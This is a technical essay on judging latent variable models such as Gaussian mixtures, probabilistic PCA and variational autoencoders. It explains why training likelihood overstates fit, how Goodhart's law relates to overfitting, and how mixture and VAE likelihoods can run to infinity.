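# Judging latent variable models by the likelihood they were trained on: why it misleads and how to check the fit

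## Latent variable models, maximum likelihood and Goodhart's law

A latent variable model is a probability model that explains each observation, x, through an unobserved quantity, z, called the latent variable. For example, z might be the style of handwriting behind a scanned digit or the disease behind a patient's test results. Statisticians use such models to find groups in data, compress many measurements into a few, fill in missing values and generate new data that resemble the old. They usually fit the models by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Many then quote this probability as evidence that the model is good. The objection to this practice is known as Goodhart's law, a term from monetary economics.

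Every model of this kind has a two-step story about where an observation comes from. First draw z from a distribution p(z), the prior. Then draw x from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on the z just drawn. Since z stays hidden, the probability of x has to average over every value z might have taken:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

When z can take only a few values, the integral is a sum. Beaulac (2021), in *A moment-matching metric for latent variable generative models*, defines the model using a function that turns each z into the parameters of a simple distribution for x, such as a mean and a variance. The construction is appealing because the average over all the p(x|z) can have a very complicated shape even though each one is simple. Drawing z and then drawing x from p(x|z) also produces new data.

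### Three examples

In a Gaussian mixture, z picks one of K normal distributions, the components. Component j has probability πⱼ, mean μⱼ and covariance Σⱼ, so that

p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K)

Suppose a mixture has two equally likely Gaussian components, with means 0 and 4 and variance 1 each. The density at x = 0 is 0.1995, nearly all of it from the first component. At x = 2, halfway between the means, the density is 0.0540, and the two components contribute equally.

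Probabilistic principal component analysis (pPCA) has a continuous z. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the few directions along which a data set varies most, but it has no probability model; *Probabilistic principal component analysis* (Tipping and Bishop, 1999) supplied one. In pPCA, z is a short vector of independent standard normal variables, and x = Wz + b + noise, where W is a matrix, b is a fixed vector and the noise is normal with the same variance σ² in every direction. A linear function of normal variables is normal, so the integral has an exact answer: x follows a normal distribution with mean b and covariance WWᵀ + σ²I. For data with 18 measurements per observation, this covariance has 36 free parameters when z has two dimensions, compared with 171 for an unrestricted covariance matrix.

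The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, replaces the matrix W in pPCA with a neural network called the decoder. For black-and-white images, the decoder takes in a z and outputs the probability that each pixel is on. The pixels are independent given z, but averaged over z they can depend on one another in almost any way, which is why Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe such models as infinite mixtures. With a neural network as the decoder, the integral for p(x) can no longer be computed exactly.

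### Likelihood, and why it makes an attractive target

The likelihood of a model is the probability, or for continuous data the density, that it assigns to a data set. If the observations are independent, the likelihood is a product of many factors, often tiny, so in practice everyone uses its logarithm, which is a sum. Natural logarithms give the log-likelihood in nats, and a difference of one nat is a factor of e, about 2.72, in likelihood. Under the mixture above, the observations 0 and 2 have log-likelihoods of −1.61 and −2.92 nats, for a total of −4.53, or −2.27 per observation.

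A log-likelihood such as −2.27 means very little by itself; only differences between models on the same data in the same units are informative. The log-likelihood of continuous data can be positive, because densities can exceed one, and it depends on the units of measurement. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres lowers the log-density of every observation by log 100, about 4.6 nats, without making the model any worse.

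Why maximise this quantity rather than some other? Suppose the observations come independently from a true distribution p₀, which nobody knows. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from p₀ to the model p is

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = E₀[log p₀(x)] − E₀[log p(x)]

where E₀ is an average over observations from p₀. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Its first term does not involve the model at all. Making the divergence small is therefore the same task as making the second average, E₀[log p(x)], large. That average is out of reach too, since it runs over p₀, but a sample of N observations provides an estimate of it:

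(1/N) [log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_N)] ≈ E₀[log p(x)]

The left-hand side is the average log-likelihood. Whoever maximises it minimises an estimate of the divergence from the truth to the model, up to a constant that no choice of parameters can change. (Kingma and Welling's tutorial states the identity for the observed data points themselves rather than for p₀. With continuous data the constant in that version is infinite, so the version with p₀ is the safer one to remember.)

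This is a strong reason to use likelihood, because the divergence compares whole distributions rather than a single feature such as the mean or variance. Nobody can compute the constant, but it cancels when two models are compared. If model A's expected log-likelihood per observation is 0.3 nats above model B's, then A is closer to the truth by exactly 0.3 nats of divergence. However, the measure is asymmetric. It penalizes a model without limit for giving almost no probability to places where data fall, but only slightly for spreading probability over places where they never do. Kingma and Welling attribute the blurriness of VAE images to this asymmetry, since a model that cannot match the data exactly scores better by being too spread out than by being too narrow.

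### How fitting works

The maximum likelihood fit of pPCA has an explicit formula. Tipping and Bishop proved that the likelihood is highest when the columns of W span the same space as the leading eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix (the directions of greatest variance) and σ² equals the average variance along the directions left out. They also found that rotating the latent axes leaves the likelihood unchanged, so even the highest likelihood cannot be used to determine which latent axes are the "real" ones.

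The Gaussian mixture has no such formula, because the problem is circular. If someone revealed which component each observation came from, the best means and covariances would be simple averages within each group. If someone revealed the means and covariances, it would be easy to compute which component each observation probably came from. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and goes round this circle. Its E-step computes, for every observation xᵢ and component j, the posterior probability of the component given the observation:

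rᵢⱼ = πⱼ N(xᵢ; μⱼ, Σⱼ) / p(xᵢ)

In the two-component example, x = 0 belongs to the first component with probability 0.9997, and x = 2 belongs to each with probability one half. The M-step recomputes each component's mean and covariance as averages over all the data, weighted by these probabilities rᵢⱼ, and sets πⱼ to the average of rᵢⱼ over the data points. The E-step then runs again with the new parameters.

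No round of EM ever lowers the likelihood. But the climb may end on a minor peak, since, as Mattei and Frellsen (2018) note in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, the algorithm guarantees only a local optimum. Two people who fit the same mixture to the same data can get different answers, and the usual remedy is to start from several guesses and keep the best result. (Sometimes there is no highest peak to find, because the likelihood of a mixture with unrestricted variances can run to infinity.)

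EM breaks down for the VAE at the E-step. The posterior of z given x is p(x|z) p(z) / p(x), and the denominator is the very integral that nobody can compute. Kingma and Welling's answer was to train a second network, the encoder, to guess the posterior. It takes in x and puts out the mean and variances of a normal distribution q(z|x). What the two networks maximise together is a substitute for the log-likelihood, and its derivation is short. For every z, p(x) = p(x,z) / p(z|x). Take logarithms, average over z drawn from q, then add and subtract log q(z|x):

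log p(x) = E_q[log p(x,z) − log p(z|x)]

= E_q[log p(x,z) − log q(z|x)] + E_q[log q(z|x) − log p(z|x)]

The last term, KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), is the divergence between the encoder's approximation and the true posterior. Because it cannot be negative, the term before it can never exceed log p(x) and is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Every quantity in the ELBO can be evaluated or estimated by sampling, and the ELBO is lower than log p(x) by exactly this divergence.

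The same bound has a second form, which explains the "autoencoder" in the model's name:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is large when the decoder can reconstruct x from the z that the encoder produces. The second penalizes values of z that would be unusual under the prior. In their experiments, Kingma and Welling took 100 observations at a time, drew a single random z for each, and adjusted the weights of both networks in the direction that raised the bound. To make the random draw differentiable, they wrote z as the encoder's mean plus its standard deviation times a separate noise variable.

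*Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes* (Yang, 2022) relates VAE training to the older expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. Improving the encoder is an approximate E-step, improving the decoder is an approximate M-step, and VAE training does both at once. In exact EM, each E-step sets the approximate posterior equal to the true posterior, which closes the gap between the lower bound and the log-likelihood.

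For a VAE, a gap generally remains between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, so comparing models by ELBO can rank them wrongly. Suppose one VAE assigns an image a log-likelihood of −90 nats and has a gap of 5, while a second assigns it −92 with a gap of 1. Their ELBOs are −95 and −93, so the second model ranks higher only because its encoder is better.

### Grading without an answer sheet

In supervised learning, a model can be checked against labels. If a network is trained to recognise animals, for example, we can check whether it outputs "cat" for a photograph labelled "cat". Fitting a latent variable model is normally unsupervised, with no labels. The aim is to capture the distribution of x, but the data include neither the correct values of p(x) nor the true z, so there is, as Beaulac puts it, "no direct measure of success".

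People still have to decide which of their models to keep. According to Beaulac, those who propose new latent variable models tend either to report a likelihood or to show generated samples for readers to judge by eye. Judging samples is subjective, and researchers may be tempted to show only the best-looking ones. The likelihood is a number with a respectable theory behind it, and the fitting software has often computed it already, so researchers often use the fitting criterion to evaluate the model as well.

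Beaulac objects that Goodhart's law rules this out. The law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began setting monetary targets, and each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." Goodhart (2006) used the same wording in an article on the European Central Bank. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog and apparently Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation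 and no deeper analysis.

The best-known wording of the law comes from other writers. In 1996 Keith Hoskin, writing about the history of accountability, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took it up from Hoskin in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in the glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law*, cite page 308 of that paper for the now standard sentence: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Beaulac's argument uses this later form.

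The part of Goodhart's law that concerns incentives has no counterpart in fitting a latent variable model by maximum likelihood. Banks, borrowers and universities change their behaviour when someone sets them a target, but a data set does not change when an optimiser fits a model to it.

Maximizing the likelihood can still break the link between a high average log-likelihood on a sample and a small divergence from p₀. The link is sound for parameters fixed before seeing the data, because the sample average is then an unbiased estimate of E₀[log p(x)]. But fitting searches a vast number of parameter settings and keeps the one with the highest average on this particular sample. That average is high partly because the model is close to p₀ and partly because the parameters fit accidents of the sample, so it is biased upward as an estimate of E₀[log p(x)].

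Beaulac concludes that one should not rely strictly on the likelihood to evaluate models trained with it. That is right as a warning about training likelihood, but Goodhart's law shows less about likelihood in general. The optimiser fitted the parameters to the training data, not to fresh observations, so the average log-likelihood of fresh observations is again an unbiased estimate. Goodhart's law also doesn't give the size of the upward bias in the training likelihood, which might be a hundredth of a nat per observation or a thousand nats, depending on the model and the amount of data.

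## Measuring how far the training score flatters a model

The bias can be calculated exactly for the simplest model. Suppose x₁, …, xₙ are independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known variance 1. The model is also a normal distribution with variance 1, and maximum likelihood sets its mean to the sample average, x̄. The mean is the only number estimated and there is no latent variable, so the bias comes entirely from estimating the mean.

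Under the fitted model an observation x has log-density −½ log 2π − ½(x − x̄)², so everything depends on how far observations lie from x̄. In the training sample the squared distance averages 1 − 1/n, a little less than the true variance, because x̄ is the point that makes the sum of those squares as small as possible. A new observation had no influence on x̄. Its distance from x̄ combines its own variance, 1, with the variance of x̄, 1/n, so the squared distance averages 1 + 1/n. The expected log-likelihoods per observation are therefore

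training data: −½ log 2π − ½ + 1/(2n)

new data: −½ log 2π − ½ − 1/(2n)

The difference is the optimism of the training likelihood, which here is exactly 1/n at every sample size. With ten observations, the fitted model scores −1.369 nats on its training data and −1.469 on new data, on average. A model with the true mean μ would average −1.419 on both. So half of the optimism arises because x̄ lies closer to the sample than μ does, and half because the error in x̄ lowers the score on new data.

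Nothing is wrong with the model in this example. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) point out in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* that a fitted model will on average predict its own data better than future data, even when the family of models includes the true model.

### From one parameter to many

The same two halves appear in a model with p parameters. Let θ₀ be the parameter vector with the highest expected log-likelihood and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate. Near its peak a smooth log-likelihood is close to a parabola, so the training log-likelihood, summed over all n observations, is higher at θ̂ than at θ₀ by about

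(n/2) (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ J (θ̂ − θ₀)

where J is the matrix of curvatures per observation. The expected log-likelihood of new data has its peak at θ₀ and nearly the same curvature, so it is lower at θ̂ than at θ₀ by about the same amount. If the model is correct and n is large, n(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀJ(θ̂ − θ₀) behaves like a sum of p squared standard normal variables, whose mean is p. Each half then comes to p/2. Adding them and dividing by n gives

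optimism ≈ p/n

Kitagawa (2025), in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*, writes the bias as these two halves plus a third term, which is the luck of the draw: how well θ₀ itself happens to score on this particular sample. The luck averages zero, but it can be large. In the one-mean example with ten observations its standard deviation is 0.22 nats per observation, more than twice the optimism, so a training score will quite often turn out lower than the score on new data. When two models are compared on the same sample, however, much of the luck is common to both and cancels. The optimism doesn't cancel if one model has more parameters. (The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, corrects for this by subtracting p from the total.)

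The data in the earlier discussion of probabilistic principal component analysis have 18 measurements per observation. With a two-dimensional z, the model has 18 means and 36 covariance parameters, or 54 in all. An unrestricted normal distribution has 18 + 171 = 189. With 1,000 observations, the formula gives an optimism of 0.054 nats per observation for the smaller model and 0.189 for the larger. This gives the larger model an advantage of 0.135 nats per observation, or 135 nats over the whole data set, even if it is no closer to the truth.

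### Where the formula fails

The formula depends on several assumptions. Mitchell, Allman and Rhodes (2022), in *A generalized AIC for models with singularities and boundaries*, list the usual regularity conditions. The true parameter must lie in the interior of the parameter space, the likelihood must vary smoothly, the Fisher information matrix (which equals J when the model is correct) must be invertible, and the estimate must converge to the true value. The derivation above also assumed a correct model and a large sample.

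The sample-size assumption is the easiest to check. For an unrestricted normal distribution in D dimensions fitted to normal data, the exact optimism is p/(n − D − 2). In the example above, that is 0.193 instead of 0.189, a negligible difference. With 30 observations instead of 1,000, it is 18.9 nats per observation, three times p/n.

When the model is wrong, the number of parameters no longer determines the optimism. Kitagawa fitted a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance to data from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. If the data were normal, the two parameters would give a total optimism (n times the optimism per observation) of about 2 nats. For Laplace data the theoretical value is 3.5, because the heavy tails make the estimated variance much noisier. Simulations with 1,600 observations gave 3.502. More data reduce the optimism per observation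 but do not bring the total back to 2.

Boundaries can instead lower the total optimism. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a coin that the model assumes is at least as likely to land heads as tails. If the coin is fair, then about half the time the data contain more tails than heads, so the estimate stays at one half and nothing is fitted. The total optimism is half a nat, although the model has one parameter.

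For latent variable models, the most troublesome condition is that the Fisher information matrix must be invertible. A model is singular when different parameters can give the same distribution in a way that leaves this matrix without an inverse. *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation* (2024) lists mixtures, hidden Markov models, factor models and neural networks as singular. For example, if a mixture has one component too many, the spare component can have weight zero and any mean, or it can duplicate another component and share its weight in any proportion. The likelihood then stays constant along some directions from its maximum, whereas the derivation assumed that it curves downward in every direction, like a parabola.

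In *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes*, LaMont and Wiggins (2015) drew samples of 100 observations from a mixture of four exponential distributions with decay rates 1, 2, 3 and 5, and fitted a four-component mixture to each sample. The model has seven free parameters, but they computed a total optimism of only 3.33 nats. The components are so similar that 100 observations are barely enough to tell them apart, so much of the model's apparent flexibility has no effect.

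So p/n is a good guide for probabilistic principal component analysis with plenty of data, a rough one for a mixture, and no guide for a VAE. For a VAE with a million weights and 60,000 training images, the formula gives an optimism of about 17 nats per image. There is no reason to believe that number, because the weights are far from identifiable and training usually stops well short of the maximum.

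### Picking the best of many fits

Singular models can also have far more optimism than their parameters suggest, because fitting them can involve selecting among many candidates. LaMont and Wiggins study a model for m independent measurements, each with variance 1, in which every mean is zero except one, and the fit has to choose which. Maximum likelihood picks the measurement furthest from zero, x, and sets its mean to x. If every mean is really zero, this raises the training log-likelihood by x²/2 and lowers the expected log-likelihood of new data by x²/2, so the optimism is the average of x². With one candidate that average is 1, as before. With a hundred candidates, x² is the largest of a hundred squared standard normal variables, and its average is about 7.7. For large m the average grows roughly like 2 log m. The model has one continuous parameter whatever the value of m, so counting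 continuous parameters misses the optimism added by the search.

The search can also be part of the fitting procedure, where it is easy to miss. In another simulation, LaMont and Wiggins fitted a seasonal curve as a sum of waves. When they added the waves in a fixed order, lowest frequency first, each coefficient added about one nat of optimism. When they added whichever remaining wave looked largest, each coefficient added about 2 log n nats once only noise was left, where n is the number of time points. Someone who corrected both procedures by counting coefficients would have kept many waves of pure noise in the second.

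Decision analysts call the general effect the optimizer's curse. In an illustration by James Smith and Robert Winkler, reproduced in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With thirty options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the highest estimate is too high by about two standard deviations.

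These figures should be applied to training likelihoods with some care, because they assume independent errors, and models fitted to the same data share much of their error. If twenty restarts of the EM algorithm all reach the same peak, picking the best adds no bias. If they reach different peaks, picking the best brings the search nearer to the global maximum, where the training likelihood generally overstates the fit by more than it does after a single run. Restarts are still worth doing, but they make the winner's training score a less reliable measure of fit.

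Choosing a model size by training likelihood is much worse, because a larger model that contains a smaller one can never have a lower maximum likelihood, whatever the data. When Beaulac simulated data from a three-component mixture and selected the number of components by likelihood without a penalty, he got twenty, the most he had fitted.

Choosing a model by its score on new data can also make that score too high. Suppose ten models are equally good, and each has a score on a validation set with 0.02 nats of independent error. The best of the ten scores will be too high by about 0.03 nats on average. That bias may be acceptable when the aim is to choose a sensible model, but an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's score requires further data that played no part in the choice.

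### Which part of Goodhart's law applies to likelihood

Beaulac concludes from Goodhart's law that models trained on likelihood should be judged by a different criterion. He adds that comparing two models by likelihood is unfair when only one was trained on it.

The argument conflates the choice of which criterion to compute with the choice of which data to compute it on. Anyone grading a model has to make both choices, which together give four combinations.

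| | On the training data | On new data |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood** | Biased upward by optimism and selection; may not measure what the user needs | Unbiased for E₀[log p(x)]; may still not measure what the user needs |
| **Another criterion** | Often biased in the model's favour; may pick up faults that likelihood misses | Free of bias from reuse; still limited to what the criterion measures |

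Beaulac's argument rules out the top row. The derivation of optimism rules out the left-hand column, or at least trusting its scores as they stand, because all of the bias came from fitting and grading the model on the same observations.

We can test which reading is right by changing the training criterion and keeping the data. This time we fit the one-mean model by minimising the sum of absolute errors, which gives the sample median, and then score it by likelihood on the same sample. The optimism in this model equals the covariance between the fitted mean and x̄, which is 1/n when the fitted mean is x̄ itself. In normal samples the difference between the median and x̄ is independent of x̄, so the median's optimism is also exactly 1/n, and training on a different criterion has removed none of the bias here.

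The example is also evidence against the charge of unfairness. The mean chosen by likelihood beats the median by the same margin on the training data as on new data, so the comparison is fair on both. The margins don't generally match. A mean fixed before seeing the data has no optimism, so comparing it with x̄ on the training data would favour x̄ by 1/n. On new data, any two models can be compared fairly by likelihood, however they were trained, provided that closeness to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence is what matters.

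Beaulac's replacement, the moment gap, compares the mean and second moment of the data with those of the fitted model. He defines it on the data set used for fitting, which puts it in the bottom left of the table. Changing the criterion doesn't by itself remove the bias, because a normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood matches the mean of its training data exactly but not the mean of a fresh sample.

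The moment gap has another fault, which lies in the criterion itself, so fresh data would not fix it. Beaulac concedes that a single normal distribution scores very well on it, and this would remain true on a large new sample, even one with three clearly separate clusters. Likelihood may have faults of the same kind, but whether it does depends on what the model is for, not on whether the model was trained to maximise it.

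To his credit, Beaulac follows his own rule. After adding the moment gap to a VAE's training objective, he does not use the gap to evaluate that VAE. He relies instead on visual inspection and the Fréchet inception distance, which compares real and generated images using features from a neural network. But he did not need to drop the gap entirely, because computing it on images kept out of training would still have measured how well the model captured the first two moments.

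### Is overfitting an instance of Goodhart's law?

Overfitting can be described in Goodhart's terms. The goal is good performance on new data, but nobody can optimise that directly, so the training score serves as a proxy. At first both improve. Once the optimiser has run out of changes that improve both, the training score keeps rising while performance on new data levels off and, if training continues, may fall. A fall is worse than a mere gap between training and new data, because the model itself is getting worse. Practitioners therefore track a validation score during training and stop when it deteriorates.

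El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, formalise this as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the error, and they give the training set as an example. Here, G is the expected log-likelihood of new data under a given choice of parameters, and M is the average log-likelihood of the training data. Optimisation means drawing candidates at random and keeping only those with the highest M. The question is how G changes among the candidates kept as the selection becomes stricter.

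If G and the error ξ are independent, the effect of optimising M on G depends on how quickly large errors become rare. When both are normal, G keeps improving, although its correlation with M among the survivors slowly falls to zero. When G is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, G improves for a while and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of M is useless but not harmful. When the error follows a power law, so that huge errors are not very rare, G first rises and then falls back towards the average it had before selection. This is the strong form of the law, in which further optimisation does harm.

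*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that with normal tails, a very high total most likely comes from the goal and the error both being fairly high, while with heavy tails it most likely comes from one of them being enormous. If the error has the heavier tail, the enormous one will nearly always be the error. Even then, as long as the two are independent, selecting for a high total can't leave the goal worse on average than picking at random.

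Without independence, there is no such floor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every value of the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give another case, in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, so selection drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster in their example when the tail is lighter, so the rule that heavy tails are the dangerous ones also fails.

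Less of this carries over to fitting a model than one might hope. In the one-mean example G and ξ are far from independent, because both depend on the fitted mean θ. As θ varies, G traces a parabola with its peak at μ, and ξ traces a straight line with slope x̄ − μ. An optimiser that climbs towards x̄ may pass μ on the way, after which the new-data score falls while the training score rises. Strictly speaking, this is the harmful kind of over-optimisation, but when it happens the average loss is only 1/(2n), or 0.05 nats per observation with a sample of ten. El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting as an apparent case of Goodhart's law, but say it is not yet clear which distribution over a model's parameters to assume, or how their analysis could best be used to predict overfitting.

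An obvious objection is that overfitting is ordinary estimation error, so Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain it. The derivation at the start of this section used only the variance of a sample mean. Kitagawa attributes the bias to using the same data twice, and that explanation gives the bias's size, the rate at which it shrinks and the remedy, none of which Goodhart's law provides. In a regular model with a fixed number of parameters, optimism also vanishes as n grows, whereas testing more pupils does not stop a school from teaching to the test.

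The objection seems right for the fitting of a single model. Overfitting does match the popular wording of Goodhart's law, but calling it that adds no predictions to those we already had from statistics. The law is more useful as a warning about long searches in which nobody has counted the attempts, as when many people tune their models against the same public test set for years. The selection bias there is real, but no formula can correct for it without a record of the attempts.

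## Guarding against fits whose likelihood runs to infinity

The optimism was finite in the examples so far, but it can be infinite for a Gaussian mixture whose components have separate variances, because the training likelihood has no maximum. Shrinking one component onto a single observation raises the likelihood without limit but doesn't make the model any better at describing the data.

### Five points and one shrinking component

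Take the observations −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The best single normal distribution has mean 0 and variance 2, and it gives them a total log-likelihood of −8.83 nats. Now use two equally likely components. The wide one keeps mean 0 and variance 2, while the narrow one sits exactly on the observation 1 with standard deviation s. The log-likelihood of that observation is

log(½ × 0.220 + ½ × 0.399/s)

where 0.220 is its density under the wide component. The second term grows without limit as s shrinks. The other four points soon get nothing from the narrow component, but the wide one still covers them at half its former density. Each of them therefore loses ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and loses no more however small s becomes.

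| s | Log-likelihood of the observation 1 | Training total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | −9.34 |
| 0.01 | 3.00 | −7.09 |
| 0.001 | 5.30 | −4.79 |
| 0.0001 | 7.60 | −2.49 |
| 0.000001 | 12.20 | 2.12 |

Once the narrow component supplies most of the density at its own centre, each tenfold cut in s adds about ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the log-likelihood. The mixture's log-likelihood first exceeds that of the single normal distribution somewhere between s = 0.1 and s = 0.01, and it keeps rising as s shrinks further.

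The spike has very little effect on the model's score on new data. The mixture's density is always at least half the wide component's, so a new observation scores at most 0.69 nats lower than it would under the wide component alone. If the weights are free, EM would cut the narrow component's weight to about one fifth, its share of the data, and a new observation could then lose at most ln(5/4), or 0.22 nats. With 1,000 observations and a spike on one of them, the loss is about 0.001 nats. Scoring on held-out data corrects the ordinary optimism of the training score, but a single spike may barely lower the held-out score. The damage is larger when the model needed the lost component for something else, such as a second cluster.

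The likelihood of a single normal distribution can't run to infinity this way. As the distribution shrinks onto one point, the log-density there grows only like log(1/s), while the log-densities at the other four points fall like 1/s². Mallik (2025) uses the same construction in *Orbit-Hausdorff Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimators for the Folded Normal Model* to prove that with two or more components, the likelihood is unbounded for any sample. Mixtures of two-parameter gamma distributions have the same problem, according to *Byzantine-tolerant distributed learning of finite mixture models under partial corruptions* (2026).

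In several dimensions, the likelihood can run to infinity when a component collapses in just one direction. In a plane, a component can flatten onto the line through any two observations. Snoussi and Mohammad-Djafari, in *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture*, show that this creates infinitely many degenerate solutions. They note that degeneracy becomes more frequent as the dimension grows and less frequent with more data. When they drew 100 points from ten normal distributions arranged in a circle, maximum likelihood returned sharp spikes instead of the circle.

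EM can reach such a fit very quickly. Rocci, Gattone and Di Mari (2016), in *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling*, cite a proof that a degenerate solution attracts the algorithm once the parameters are close to it, and that EM then diverges extremely fast. With the five points, the M-step sets the narrow component's variance to a weighted average of squared distances, and the neighbours at distance 1 get weights that shrink like exp(−1/(2s²)). Starting from s = 0.1, a single round reduces s to about 10⁻¹⁰ and adds roughly 20 nats. The next round makes s so small that a computer rounds it to zero.

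### Peaks that are finite but useless

Some bad fits have a finite likelihood, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose that two of 100 observations from a standard normal distribution lie 0.0004 apart near zero, about the usual gap for the closest pair in such a sample. Adding a component midway between them, with weight 0.02 and standard deviation 0.0002, raises the total log-likelihood about 6 nats above its value under the true distribution. Shrinking the component further while it stays midway would lower its density at both points. The fit is therefore at a local peak, and EM can stop there without any numerical warning, even though the two points are close only by chance.

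Statisticians call such peaks spurious maxima. Rocci and colleagues cite Kiefer's 1978 proof that the likelihood of a univariate mixture also has a local maximum that converges to the true parameters as the sample grows, and does so as efficiently as possible. Maximum likelihood therefore still works for mixtures, provided that "the maximum likelihood estimate" means this local peak and not the highest point of the surface. Chen (2016), in *Consistency of the MLE under mixture models*, complains that consistency of the plain estimate is "often erroneously assumed" for normal mixtures. Kiefer's theorem also gives no way of recognising the right peak among the many in a given sample.

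The usual advice is to restart EM several times, because a single run can stop at a peak that is too low. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) proved in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* that with three or more components, such peaks exist even with infinite data and well-separated, equally weighted components, and that they can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. But each extra run is another chance of hitting a spike, and if one does, choosing the run with the highest likelihood will select the spike.

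### The same failure in variational autoencoders

For continuous data, the decoder of a VAE often outputs a mean and a variance for each z. The model is then an infinite mixture of normal distributions, and Mattei and Frellsen asked whether its likelihood is bounded. Their first theorem shows that it isn't, even for a decoder with one hidden unit, about the smallest neural network there is. Choose any training point xᵢ and any direction w in the latent space, and set

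mean(z) = xᵢ

variance(z) = exp(α tanh(α w·z) − α)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Now let α grow. Wherever w·z is positive, tanh approaches 1, the exponent approaches 0 and the variance approaches 1. Wherever w·z is negative, tanh approaches −1 and the variance shrinks like exp(−2α). Under a standard normal prior each case has probability one half.

This is the five-point example again, except that both components are centered on xᵢ. As the narrow component's standard deviation shrinks, the density at xᵢ goes to infinity. The component with variance 1 keeps the density at every other training point above a fixed positive value, so the total log-likelihood diverges. It diverges faster than in one dimension because every measurement contributes. With 500 pixels, cutting the standard deviation tenfold adds about 1,150 nats.

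The resulting models are useless. Mattei and Frellsen prove in their first proposition that each one is spherically symmetric with a single peak at xᵢ, so it can generate only one training image with varying amounts of noise. They connect this with mode collapse, in which a generative model produces very little variety. More elaborate decoders have the same problem unless something restricts their variances, because a network flexible enough to approximate any function can approximate the one that produces these models.

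A likelihood can run to infinity only when it is a density, because densities have no upper bound. The log-likelihood of a VAE for black-and-white images cannot exceed zero, because its decoder outputs probabilities, which cannot exceed one.

### A ceiling on the likelihood

Zero is a very loose ceiling, and Mattei and Frellsen found a tighter one that depends on the data. It holds for binary outputs, and for Gaussian outputs whose variances cannot fall below a fixed floor. Consider every possible mixture of the decoder's output distributions, whether finite or infinite. By a result of Lindsay's from 1983, the highest likelihood belongs to a finite mixture with at most n components, where n is the number of training points. Call this mixture Ĝ. A VAE is one particular mixture of the same kind, so for every setting θ of its decoder

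ELBO ≤ log-likelihood(θ) ≤ log-likelihood(Ĝ)

The difference between the two outer quantities also limits how far the encoder can be from the true posterior.

When the n training images are binary and all different, the best mixture gives each image its own component, which produces that image with certainty, so each image has probability 1/n. For 60,000 images, the ceiling on the log-likelihood is −ln 60,000, or −11.0 nats per image. Mattei and Frellsen prove that a flexible enough decoder can come arbitrarily close to this ceiling by dividing the latent space into regions, one per component, and keeping its output almost constant within each. So a decoder can copy its training set even when the likelihood is bounded.

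Training maximises the ELBO and not the likelihood itself, so the theorem alone does not show what an optimiser will do in practice. To find out, they trained two Gaussian VAEs on the Frey faces, a set of small greyscale pictures of one man's face. One VAE had no restriction on its variances, and the other had a variance floor of 2⁻⁴ (a standard deviation of one quarter). The unrestricted model's ELBO appeared to diverge while its performance on new images kept getting worse.

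They also tried leaving the variances free and stopping when the ELBO reached the ceiling calculated for the floored model. This worked better than imposing the floor. The rule makes sense because an ELBO above that ceiling proves that some variance has dropped below 2⁻⁴, and until then the model can use small variances where they help. It also needs no validation data. But the evidence comes from one data set and one value of the floor, and the stopping point depends on that value. EM may also find only a local maximum when computing Ĝ, so the calculated ceiling can be too low and training may stop too early.

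### Recognising a degenerate fit

A bad component can usually be identified from the fitted parameters. Rocci and colleagues describe spurious solutions as having some variances and weights that are very small relative to the others. A weight of 1/n or 2/n means the component has one or two members. In more than one dimension, checking the smallest eigenvalue of each covariance matrix is safer than checking the separate variances, because a component flattened along a diagonal has no small variance on any axis.

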